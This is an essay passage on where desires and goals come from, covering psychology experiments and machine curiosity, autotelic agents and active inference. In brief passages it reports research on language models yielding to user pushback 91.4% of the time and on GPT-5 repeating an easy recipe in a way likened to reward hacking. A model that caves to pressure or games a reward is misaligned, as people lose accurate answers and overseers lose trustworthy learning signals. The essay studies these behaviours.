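White argued partly from function. Human babies are born with few skills, and a child who practises skills while fed and safe will have them when she needs them. This would explain why young animals play most when they lack nothing, which is when a drive theory expects them to rest. White's theory explains why people practise so many things that have no immediate use, but it takes the pleasure of having an effect as given. Almost any activity has some effect, so a toddler can feel effective by stacking blocks or by throwing them, and the theory gives little reason to expect one rather than the other.

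#### Curiosity

In *Curiosity and Exploration*, Berlyne (1966) recalls that when researchers first showed how often and how strongly the higher animals explore, their findings challenged the popular theories of motivation of the time. His own theory kept part of the older structure, treating information as satisfying curiosity the way food satisfies hunger. In his view, something novel, surprising or ambiguous makes an animal uncertain, and the animal explores until it has enough information to resolve the uncertainty.

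Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which draws animals and perhaps babies to new sights and sounds, from epistemic curiosity, the wish to know something. He also distinguished specific curiosity, such as wanting to know what is in a particular parcel, from diversive curiosity, in which a bored person looks for any stimulation. Diversive curiosity doesn't fit the comparison with hunger well, because the bored person wants more stimulation, so Berlyne had to add that animals prefer a moderate level of it.

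Berlyne takes the discomfort of uncertainty as given and uses it to explain what people pay attention to next. His theory explains more than White's about what will attract attention, and engineers have since built versions of curiosity into learning programs. It can also explain why interest in a parcel ends once it is open. It explains less well why a man who knows everything about steam trains has loved them for forty years.

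### Paying people to play

In 1971 Edward Deci tested how paying people for an activity affects their interest in it. He gave 24 students a puzzle called Soma, whose seven pieces fit together into many figures. Each student came for three sessions, and in the second, half of them earned a dollar for every figure they completed. Partway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes. The students could continue with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing, and an observer timed how long they spent on the puzzle.

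In the third session, when nobody was paid, the students whom Deci had paid earlier spent about 50 seconds less of their free time on the Soma puzzle than they had in the first. The others spent about 28 seconds more. Deci concluded that payment had weakened the students' intrinsic motivation, or interest in the puzzle for its own sake. The evidence was weak because the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paid students had also played more during the second session, so they may have been tired of the puzzle.

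Many experiments followed, and researchers disagreed about what they showed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about a hundred of them and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan responded in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that rewards for taking part in a task reduced the time people freely spent on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise increased that time by 0.33.

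In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko found that rewards could increase interest in initially dull tasks. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether to average dull and interesting tasks together. It makes sense to keep them apart when asking where wants come from, since rewards can't undermine an interest that nobody had. On interesting tasks, expected, tangible rewards do seem to reduce interest modestly.

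Deci and Ryan built self-determination theory around results like these. They argue that goals get their psychological force from three needs: competence, relatedness (closeness to other people) and autonomy (acting willingly rather than under pressure) (Deci and Ryan, 2000). This would explain why money and praise can have opposite effects. The student learns from praise that she is good at the puzzle, but payment may make her feel that someone else is directing her.

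*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) calls the three needs the psychological equivalents of physical needs, such as food and water, and maintains that people suffer when they go unmet. The theory can therefore avoid the endless list of drives by counting a wish as a need only if frustrating it does harm. A man may badly want a sports car, for example, without needing one.

Self-determination theory takes these needs as given. It doesn't explain how genes could specify a need for relatedness, which is the same puzzle Sutskever raised about social standing. It also doesn't explain why people want most of the specific things they do. A teenager might stay in a chess club because she plays well, has friends there and joined by choice, but a choir could have met all three needs.

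### Liking what is familiar

Repeated exposure is a simpler process that can lead someone to prefer chess to singing without involving any need. In 1967 a student attended a speech class at Oregon State University inside a large black bag. His classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) uses the story to introduce the hypothesis that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more, even if nothing pleasant accompanies it.

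Robert Zajonc gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. "Happiness", for example, appeared 761 times in the standard word count and "unhappiness" 49 times. Students' liking for seven vegetables also rose with how much of each American farms produced, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

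These correlations don't show which is the cause. As Zajonc pointed out, people may like roses because so many grow, but growers may plant many roses because people like them. He therefore ran experiments with material that was new to everyone. Seventy-two people saw and pronounced made-up "Turkish" words, each of which appeared 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. They then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was. The number of times a given word appeared varied from person to person, so no word had an advantage because of its sound. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice.

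The words might have seemed better because practice made them easier to say, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with invented characters resembling Chinese, which people only looked at. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. In both experiments, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two mattered about as much as going from five to ten. Later work suggests that people don't need to notice the exposures. In *Additivity of Nonconscious Affect* (Murphy, Monahan and Zajonc, 1995), repetition increased liking even when characters were flashed for four milliseconds, too briefly for people to consciously recognize them.

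Repetition does not always increase liking. Results pooled from 81 articles show that liking tends to rise with repetition and then fall, though they did not show this curve for sounds. The Psychologist reports a study that found no effect for faces. Its researchers wondered whether people are reluctant to say that they like or dislike someone based on their face.

Mere exposure comes closer than the other theories to explaining how a first liking arises. The people in Zajonc's experiments had no earlier attitude to the characters and got nothing for looking at them. The theory still assumes a general disposition to warm to the familiar. One explanation for this disposition is that animals are wary of anything new and relax when it turns out to be harmless. Another is that familiar things are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a quality of the thing. Neither conflicts with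 Berlyne's claim that novelty attracts, because people can stare at something without liking it. They can also like something without wanting it. Someone who rates a character favourably after 25 exposures may have no wish to see it again.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) looked for the same effect in language models, using simulated social media. Qwen2.5 7B rated repeated statements higher on every quality it judged, as mere exposure predicts. GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth and importance did not change. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements as slightly more true but lower on other qualities. These differences suggest that familiarity does not produce liking in every system that learns from examples.

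Zajonc's finding about common words also has a counterpart in reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), the earlier study of "Freedom" and "Love", found that common words scored higher in all ten reward models as answers to a question about the best thing. But they also scored higher in seven of the ten as answers to a question about the worst thing, where a liking for common words should have lowered their scores. It seems more likely that the reward models kept a bias towards probable words from pretraining, as the study suggests.

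### Preferences made on the spot

In the mere exposure account, repetition changes an attitude that a person already has. The preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found suggest that a person may have no attitude until somebody asks for one. One bet in a well-known pair gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher price on the second.

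Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the two questions draw attention to different features. People naming a price start from the amount they could win, and the $16 prize pulls the price up even after they allow for the poor odds. People choosing between the bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people put a ranking together from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than reporting one they already had.

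Careless answers could produce some disagreement between choices and prices, and *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines how noise affects the comparison. But simple carelessness should produce reversals in both directions, and most go the same way. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found this pattern again in new experiments and extended it to payments at different dates. When people chose between two options, they usually took the safer or earlier payment, but when they valued each option separately, they put higher values on the riskier and later ones. The study attributes both reversals to the difficulty of comparing options that differ in more than one respect.

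People do not invent all their preferences on demand. Participants in these experiments did not need a particular kind of question to prefer $16 to $4 at the same odds. The bets were deliberately close, so existing wants did not fully determine how a person ranked them, and the method of asking determined the rest. The theory of constructed preferences takes the desire for money and the dislike of losing as given, and explains how a person gets from them to a particular ranking. Many everyday choices, such as between two films or two brands of soap, may be close enough for the method of asking to affect them.

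### Does choosing change what people like?

In 1956 Jack Brehm published evidence that choosing between things changes how people rate them afterwards, so a ranking that someone makes up on the spot may last. He asked women to rate a set of household products, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives.

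Most of them explained it with cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. Any fault in the chosen toaster, or merit in the rejected coffee maker, conflicts with the decision, and a person can reduce the discomfort by coming to like the toaster more and the coffee maker less. Hundreds of later studies built on the idea.

#### The case that the effect is an illusion

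Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's design would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. In their clearest example, a child gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, then chooses the apple over the banana. If she is next offered the banana or the cherry, how often should she choose the banana?

In an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, researchers offered a choice between two equally rated stickers or sweets, then a choice between the rejected one and a third with the same rating. They assumed that if tastes were stable, the rejected option would be chosen half the time. The children chose it only 37% of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But equal ratings rarely mean exactly equal liking. Suppose a child picks an apple over a banana and is then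 offered the banana or a cherry. Three of the six possible rankings put the apple above the banana: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. The banana beats the cherry only in the first, so a child with stable tastes should take the banana about a third of the time.

The same reasoning applies to ratings. Suppose a group of people rank some art prints and put print A two places above print B on average. Three quarters of them then choose A, and the rest choose B. If nobody's taste changes and A is still two places ahead overall in a second ranking, the people who chose A will probably show a wider gap, since they are the ones who liked it more. Say their gap is three places. For the whole group to average two, those who chose B must now rank it one place above A. The chosen print has then gained one place on its rival in the first group and three in the second,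 an average of 1.5 places, even though nobody's taste has changed.

Chen and Risen tested this by asking some people to choose only after they had ranked everything twice. In the first study, 80 students ranked 15 prints and chose between their seventh and ninth. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it, whose choice couldn't have caused the change. The difference between the groups could easily have been chance.

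The students in that study made 12 choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints, so they may have felt little dissonance. In the second study, 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The spreading was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). About half of the spreading was therefore an artefact, and the other half may have been real.

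Chen and Risen also offered a general proof, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that it is mathematically incorrect except in a particular case. One assumption in the example above is also open to doubt, because part of a gap in a first ranking is often error. The gap may therefore shrink in the second ranking even if nobody chooses anything, and enough shrinkage would cancel the predicted spread. These objections support the older research less than they might seem to, because the 1.75 places in the first study were measured and do not depend on the proof.

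#### Choices that reveal nothing

To show that choosing changes preferences, researchers needed choices that did not reflect what people already liked. Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people rate holiday destinations, then told them that the names of two would flash on a screen too quickly to see. People were asked to choose one, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. After learning which destination they had supposedly chosen, they rated it more highly than before. Their ratings did not rise this way when a computer chose.

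Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) went further by making people believe they had chosen the option they had rejected. People picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the pictures. Those who accepted the wrong face as their choice tended to prefer it later. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this, because people's real choices would predict that they'd prefer the other face. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) and *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* also tried to avoid the flaw in Brehm's design, and both reached the conclusions in their titles.

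Believing that one has chosen something thus seems to matter more than actually choosing it. Dissonance could produce this result, but so could self-perception, a calmer process in which people work out what they like from what they think they did. Both theories assume that people care about, or at least rely on, a consistent picture of themselves, and neither explains why people wanted a holiday in the first place.

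They do explain how an accidental choice could become a preference. Someone who picks the guitar over the piano for no particular reason may come to prefer it because she picked it, then practise, improve and prefer it more. No earlier preference would explain why she favours the guitar, much as no genetic difference explained the clonal fish's different habits.

#### An essay about Putin

A related experiment avoids self-selection by having everyone write an essay against their own view. Their opinions shift towards the essay, mainly when they believe they were free to refuse. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran a version on GPT-4o, which wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. They either told the model which essay to write or said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful.

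GPT-4o's ratings after writing favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when it had no choice of which to write, and by 2.32 when it supposedly had one. Lehr and colleagues describe the larger difference under choice as an analogue of human selfhood. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues objected that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers without any self being involved. *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) responds that the original claim was only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and presents new data.

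The large shift without any choice supports the critics, because people given no choice usually change little. A model that has just written a page of praise is likely to continue praising, as the original paper acknowledges. The additional shift when the model was given a choice is harder to dismiss, but the two prompts were worded differently, and a model trained on human writing could have learned that people stand by what they volunteer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) offers some evidence that a model's own answers have a special influence on it. A model tended to keep its first answer when that answer was shown to it, but not when the experimenters attributed the answer to another model.

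### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson and Hall first used swapped faces in 2005 to find out whether people know what they have chosen. An experimenter held up two photographs, let the participant point to the more attractive face, then handed over a picture and asked for the reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to pass them the other face. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

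In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, which may matter more to people than strangers' faces, participants noticed only a third to a half of the reversals of their answers. Some argued for the opposite of the position they had just taken. One such reversal also shifted how people intended to vote.

Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task used to produce rewards for language models. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and justified their choices, but in 200 cases the page swapped in the answer they had rejected. They objected to 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is the "morning star." When the page swapped in an answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

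Participants who didn't object to the swaps may still have noticed them. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had really chosen. People working online for a small fee may also hesitate to accuse the website of a mistake. But a reward model learns from the recorded choice, so the result is the same whether or not the participant noticed. The participants agreed with the existing labels for these answers only 56.1% of the time, so many of the comparisons were probably close calls like those Lichtenstein and Slovic studied.

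Wu also told 15 language models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. These rates look better than the human result, but the models could still see their original choices and reasons. When the transcript contained the choice without the reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every error. But when a user correctly stated a model's choice and pushed it to change, the typical model gave way 91.4% of the time.

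#### Reasons and causes

Choice blindness shows that people can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made. People can also be unaware of what caused their actual choices, as an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu describes, shows. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position.

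People can be right about their reasons. Someone who says she drinks water because she is thirsty is presumably right, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no real difference to report. But when someone sincerely explains why she likes a thing, she is often giving a plausible theory about herself, based on the same evidence an observer would use. She may correctly describe the features she now enjoys but leave out what made her favour them. The cause may have been repetition, the wording of a question or an accidental choice, which the experimenters knew about only because they had arranged it.

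## Can a machine be built to set its own goals?

Like the psychologists in those experiments, engineers who build learning programs usually control the causes of a choice, because they decide what earns a reward. Since about 1990, some engineers have tried to build programs that generate their own rewards or goals. In each case the designers recorded what they put in, so we can check whether the program produced anything they did not supply.

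### Why the reward usually comes from outside

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns to maximize its total reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that the algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the reward. The standard picture places that source, called the critic, in the agent's environment, because the reward defines the problem and an agent that could rewrite it could give itself the maximum for doing nothing.

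The picture of reward coming from outside is misleading for animals, whose reward signals come from their own brains. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external part, which contains things like food, and an internal part, which contains the systems in the animal's body that turn food into a reward signal. All of an animal's rewards then come from inside the animal but outside the part of it that learns. A robot that computes its own reward in a separate module has the same arrangement, so moving the critic inside the machine doesn't by itself make the machine's goals its own.

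### Curiosity as prediction error

One way to do without an outside reward is to reward an agent for whatever it fails to predict, which resembles Berlyne's idea that novelty and surprise attract attention. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the formula

reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here s′ is what the agent sees after it acts, φ(s′) is a network's summary of it as a list of numbers, φ̂(s′) is the summary the agent predicted, and η sets the scale. The double bars mean the distance between the two lists. If η is 1 and the agent predicted (2, 5) but the summary was (2, 1), the squared distance is 16 and the reward is 8. As the agent revisits a place, its predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so it gets more reward by going somewhere new.

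An agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze. To avoid this, Pathak and colleagues trained the network that summarizes each view to predict, from two successive views, what the agent had done in between. Leaves don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the network to include them in its summary. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, it still learned to reach its goal in a maze, while a version that predicted pixels struggled.

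The agent also learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the level. It never got past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It also got stuck on the third level, where further training reduced the average distance it covered from 319 to 98. It could already predict nearly everything within reach, so it earned almost no reward and its skills decayed. Pathak and colleagues compare this loosely to boredom.

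*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in 54 environments with curiosity as their only reward. Curious agents that used Pathak's method to summarize what they saw scored higher than random ones in 75% of the Atari games. A curious agent playing both sides of Pong learned to keep the ball going for so long that the software broke down. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that game design explains some of the success, because designers tend to put new sights where a player makes progress. In games where the score had little to do with novelty, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

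### The unpredictable screen

A curious agent should also be easy to distract. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Without the television, agents that received both a curiosity reward and a reward for reaching the goal typically learned to reach it every time. The television slowed their learning drastically, although some eventually succeeded.

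Better prediction would not stop the agent from watching the television. Researchers sometimes measure the reward as surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. If the television has 30 equally likely channels, a perfect predictor gives each a probability of 1/30, so every press of the button earns ln 30, or about 3.4, and the reward never declines. Pathak's summary fails here because the agent can change the channel, and a network that has to guess whether the agent pressed the button needs to include the picture on the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the same weakness and credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the original formula for curiosity and the first remedy, both in 1991.

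Schmidhuber's remedy, which Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later developed, was to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error:

reward = earlier error − later error.

The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers.

| What the agent watches | Earlier error | Later error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
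| An unpredictable screen | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar room | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| The same room, once familiar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would choose the screen, while one rewarded for learning progress would choose the unfamiliar room and leave once it had nothing more to learn there. The second agent would get no reward from the wall or the screen, since it can learn nothing from either.

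Learning progress is harder to measure than error. An agent's error on a random screen might fall from 10.4 to 9.7 by chance, which looks like progress of 0.7 until the agent averages over many observations. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method but still describes reliable exploration around such screens as an open problem.

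### Letting a search choose the reward

In all of this work, a person wrote the formula for curiosity. Singh, Lewis and Barto had a computer search for a good reward instead, as a stand-in for evolution. This requires a separate measure of success, called fitness, which the agent never receives as such. The agent spends its life learning from some reward function r, and the researchers then score that life. The search looks for

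r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h),

where h is the history of one lifetime and F(h) is its fitness. The average covers many lifetimes in varied surroundings.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward is fitness itself, using a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

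| Reward | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that wandered aimlessly, because it planned its route from its own experience and so kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently, which kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

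Another of their experiments resembles Harlow's puzzle experiment with monkeys. An agent lived in a grid with two boxes and could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food immediately. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box reduced the penalty. The agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes and had already learned to open them when food appeared.

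The best reward can also include a need that isn't part of the fitness measure. In Singh and colleagues' earlier experiment, only food raised fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best food-only one penalised thirst, and the best results came with a penalty of about 0.04. Some agents with other rewards stayed free of thirst for much longer but ate less.

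An agent with unlimited time and a correct understanding of its world could work out that it should drink and explore in order to eat. These agents had neither, and the extra rewards made up for it. This may also explain why natural selection produced animals that want food, sex and play rather than just descendants. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Eating is more directly connected to reproductive success than play is, but both are only means to it.

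However, the search could combine only the features that researchers gave it. The researchers had included a measure of how recently the bird had done something because they expected exploration to help, so the search found how much weight to give novelty but did not come up with the idea. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by simulating births and deaths. Rewards for eating and for moving evolved in its population, but too much food stopped the evolution, and scarcer food led to smaller rewards for movement.

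### Agents that pick their own goals

A curious agent gets rewards from moment to moment but doesn't need to represent anything as a goal. Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and the signals it uses to learn them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, doesn't count agents as autotelic if they can pursue many goals but receive them from someone else.

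Such an agent might choose the goal of putting a red block in a box. It then acts, and a function inside the agent checks whether the block is in the box and issues the reward. The agent learns from the outcome and chooses again. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes how this can produce a curriculum, with the agent moving from easy goals to harder ones. The paper adds that much depends on how the agent represents goals. For instance, an agent that can only describe the positions of blocks will never set itself the goal of making a noise.

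An agent with thousands of possible goals also needs a way to choose among them. Learning progress can serve here too, as progress in achieving a goal rather than in predicting a view. But practising every goal to see which ones improve would take far too long. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, address this by having a language model estimate how likely the agent is to achieve each goal. The agent compares the current estimate with an older one,

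progress = |chance of success now − chance of success earlier|,

and mostly picks goals in proportion to the result. The absolute value means that a goal the agent is forgetting also attracts practice. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, practice at growing one plant also changes the estimate for another.

The agent, a small language model, learned in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it could pick things up and grow plants and animals. Its 25,000 goals included 20,000 impossible ones, such as growing a lion in a scene with no water for the plants this requires. Only about 25 involved growing carnivores. After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. Other methods managed this only when the researchers first sorted the goals into groups, and the agent then learned even faster.

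Gaven and colleagues' agent decided what to practise and when. Without being told to, it left lions until it had mastered plants. But it chose its goals from a list the researchers supplied rather than inventing them.

### Asking a language model for goals

A language model can write a goal in ordinary words instead of choosing one from a list. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) examines agents that design their own tasks, continue after finishing them and have lasting effects on their surroundings. The paper acknowledges that such an agent's goals are still constrained by its software and system prompt, even when the prompt is as vague as a request to maximise its "long-term creative impact". The goals of Szeider's agents were constrained in the same way, and their prompt told them to explore.

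Some engineers have gone further and used language models to tell other learning systems which tasks are interesting, on the theory that the models have learned from text what interests people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose goals as people do, comparing five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. The players then took a surprise test on all six. They earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

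People chose a potion with only two ingredients 61% of the time and repeated their previous choice 54% of the time, but they spread their choices almost evenly over the whole game. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured easy potions more strongly and repeated themselves more. People brewed the potion they wanted on 40% of turns during the game and scored 64% on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test. Both had found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose goals much as people did. It scored almost perfectly on the test for the six potions, but its runs varied less than people did.

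Asking the models to reason first, or to act as human participants, changed little. Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. That seems harsh, because nobody had told the model that the purpose was to learn, and a player who likes succeeding has a good reason to brew the same potion again. The result still weakens the case for using language models to judge what people would find interesting. Most of the models tested are now old, but testing GPT-5.4 on the same on-screen game that people played did not change the researchers' conclusions.

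The game also could not test whether people or models can invent goals, because both chose from six potions. It shows that models can differ from people, and from one another, in how they choose among goals that someone else wrote.

### Preferences as expectations

Curious agents look for surprise. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the opposite assumption, that living things act to keep surprise low. It has no separate reward. An organism has a model of the observations it expects, and what we would call its preferences are among those expectations. The surprise of an observation o is

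−ln p(o | m),

where m is the organism's model. Suppose the model gives normal blood sugar a probability of 0.95 and low blood sugar a probability of 0.01. The surprise is then about 0.05 in the normal state and 4.6 in the low one. The animal eats, and its blood sugar returns to the level that it expected all along. Because an organism can't usually calculate surprise exactly, the theory says that it minimises a related quantity called free energy.

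An obvious objection to the idea that perception and action serve only to reduce surprise is that the best way to avoid surprise would be to sit in a dark, silent room forever. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some further purpose because such a life has limited appeal.

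The standard reply is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that an animal's prior beliefs define what counts as surprising for it. Some are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and experience shapes others. A person's model gives a low probability to spending days in a dark room without food, so being there is a very surprising state for her, even though nothing in the room changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find the room surprising.

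The reply answers the objection, but only by building the animal's wants into its expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that an agent without built-in preferences acts only to get an accurate picture of the world. A modeller has to add preferences to make the agent seek what is good for it.

The preferences in active inference also can't be expectations in the ordinary sense. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell expects to wake up there tomorrow, but he still wants to leave. If experience could freely revise all his expectations, then on this theory he would come to want the cell. Some of them must therefore resist the evidence, and explaining which ones requires appealing to natural selection or earlier learning. Active inference describes how an animal might get from its preferences to its actions, but it explains the origin of those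 preferences no better than a theory of rewards does.

### Did the designer choose the goals?

A common objection to all these machines is that they don't really set their own goals, because an engineer chose the curiosity signal, the fitness measure or the prompt. To assess this objection, we need to distinguish a general motive, such as seeking what one can't predict, from the particular goals it produces in a given world.

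The objection is correct about the general motive. Pathak and colleagues designed their agent to seek prediction errors, and it could not change that motive. Singh and colleagues did not choose their agents' rewards directly, but they chose the fitness measure used to evaluate the rewards and the features from which the search could build them.

It is much weaker against the particular goals. Nobody told the agent in Super Mario Bros. to kill enemies. That aim came from the general motive, the layout of the game and the agent's own history of dying, and an engineer who knew only the formula could not have predicted it. Systems vary in how much they contribute to their goals. Gaven and colleagues' agent chose only the order in which it practised its goals. A language model that writes its own tasks also chooses their content, although it learned from people what a worthwhile task looks like.

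If goals that come from inherited motives didn't count as one's own, people would have few goals of their own either. A woman who takes up chess out of curiosity didn't choose to be curious, but we still say learning chess is her goal. One difference is that a machine's motives come from an engineer, who has intentions, unlike natural selection. This matters for deciding who is responsible for what the machine does, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the goal belongs to the machine.

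A more important difference is how long the goals last. An agent that follows learning progress drops a goal once it stops improving, whereas the woman may play chess for fifty years, long after her game has stopped getting better. The agent's goals matter only as sources of progress. Singh and colleagues note that anything that predicts an intrinsic reward can become rewarding through learning, so these goals could too, but rewards learned that way generally fade. None of these experiments produced an agent with a lasting desire, held for its own sake, that the designer or the search had not built in.

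These machines therefore originate particular goals but not the general motives behind them. In the strict sense, they don't originate even the particular goals, because a training signal partly determines what those goals are. An engineer could let an agent rewrite its own reward function, but the agent would need some standard for judging whether the new one was better. Singh and colleagues chose fitness as that standard in their experiments.

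## Is this a central unsolved problem about intelligence?

Engineers have built machines that arrive at particular goals nobody wrote down, but their general motives came from a person or from a search that a person designed. In a dispute older than electronic computers, some people think the ability to originate general motives is the main thing machines lack. Others reply that people didn't choose their general motives either, so machines lack nothing in this respect that people have.

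### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

For Lovelace, a machine could produce something new without having originated it. Elsewhere in the same notes, she suggested that somebody might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them and get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected this to be more amusing than useful.

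In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) responded to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. He thought she had correctly judged the evidence available to her. But given enough memory and speed, the Engine could have imitated any other digital computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too.

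He then considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him very often. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the paper, he described a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number.

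Surprise is a poor test of originality. That program's replies would surprise almost anyone, but few people would call them original. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing moved from whether a machine can originate something to whether it can surprise him. Surprise depends partly on the observer, and Turing admitted that he was often surprised because he had done his calculations in a hurry.

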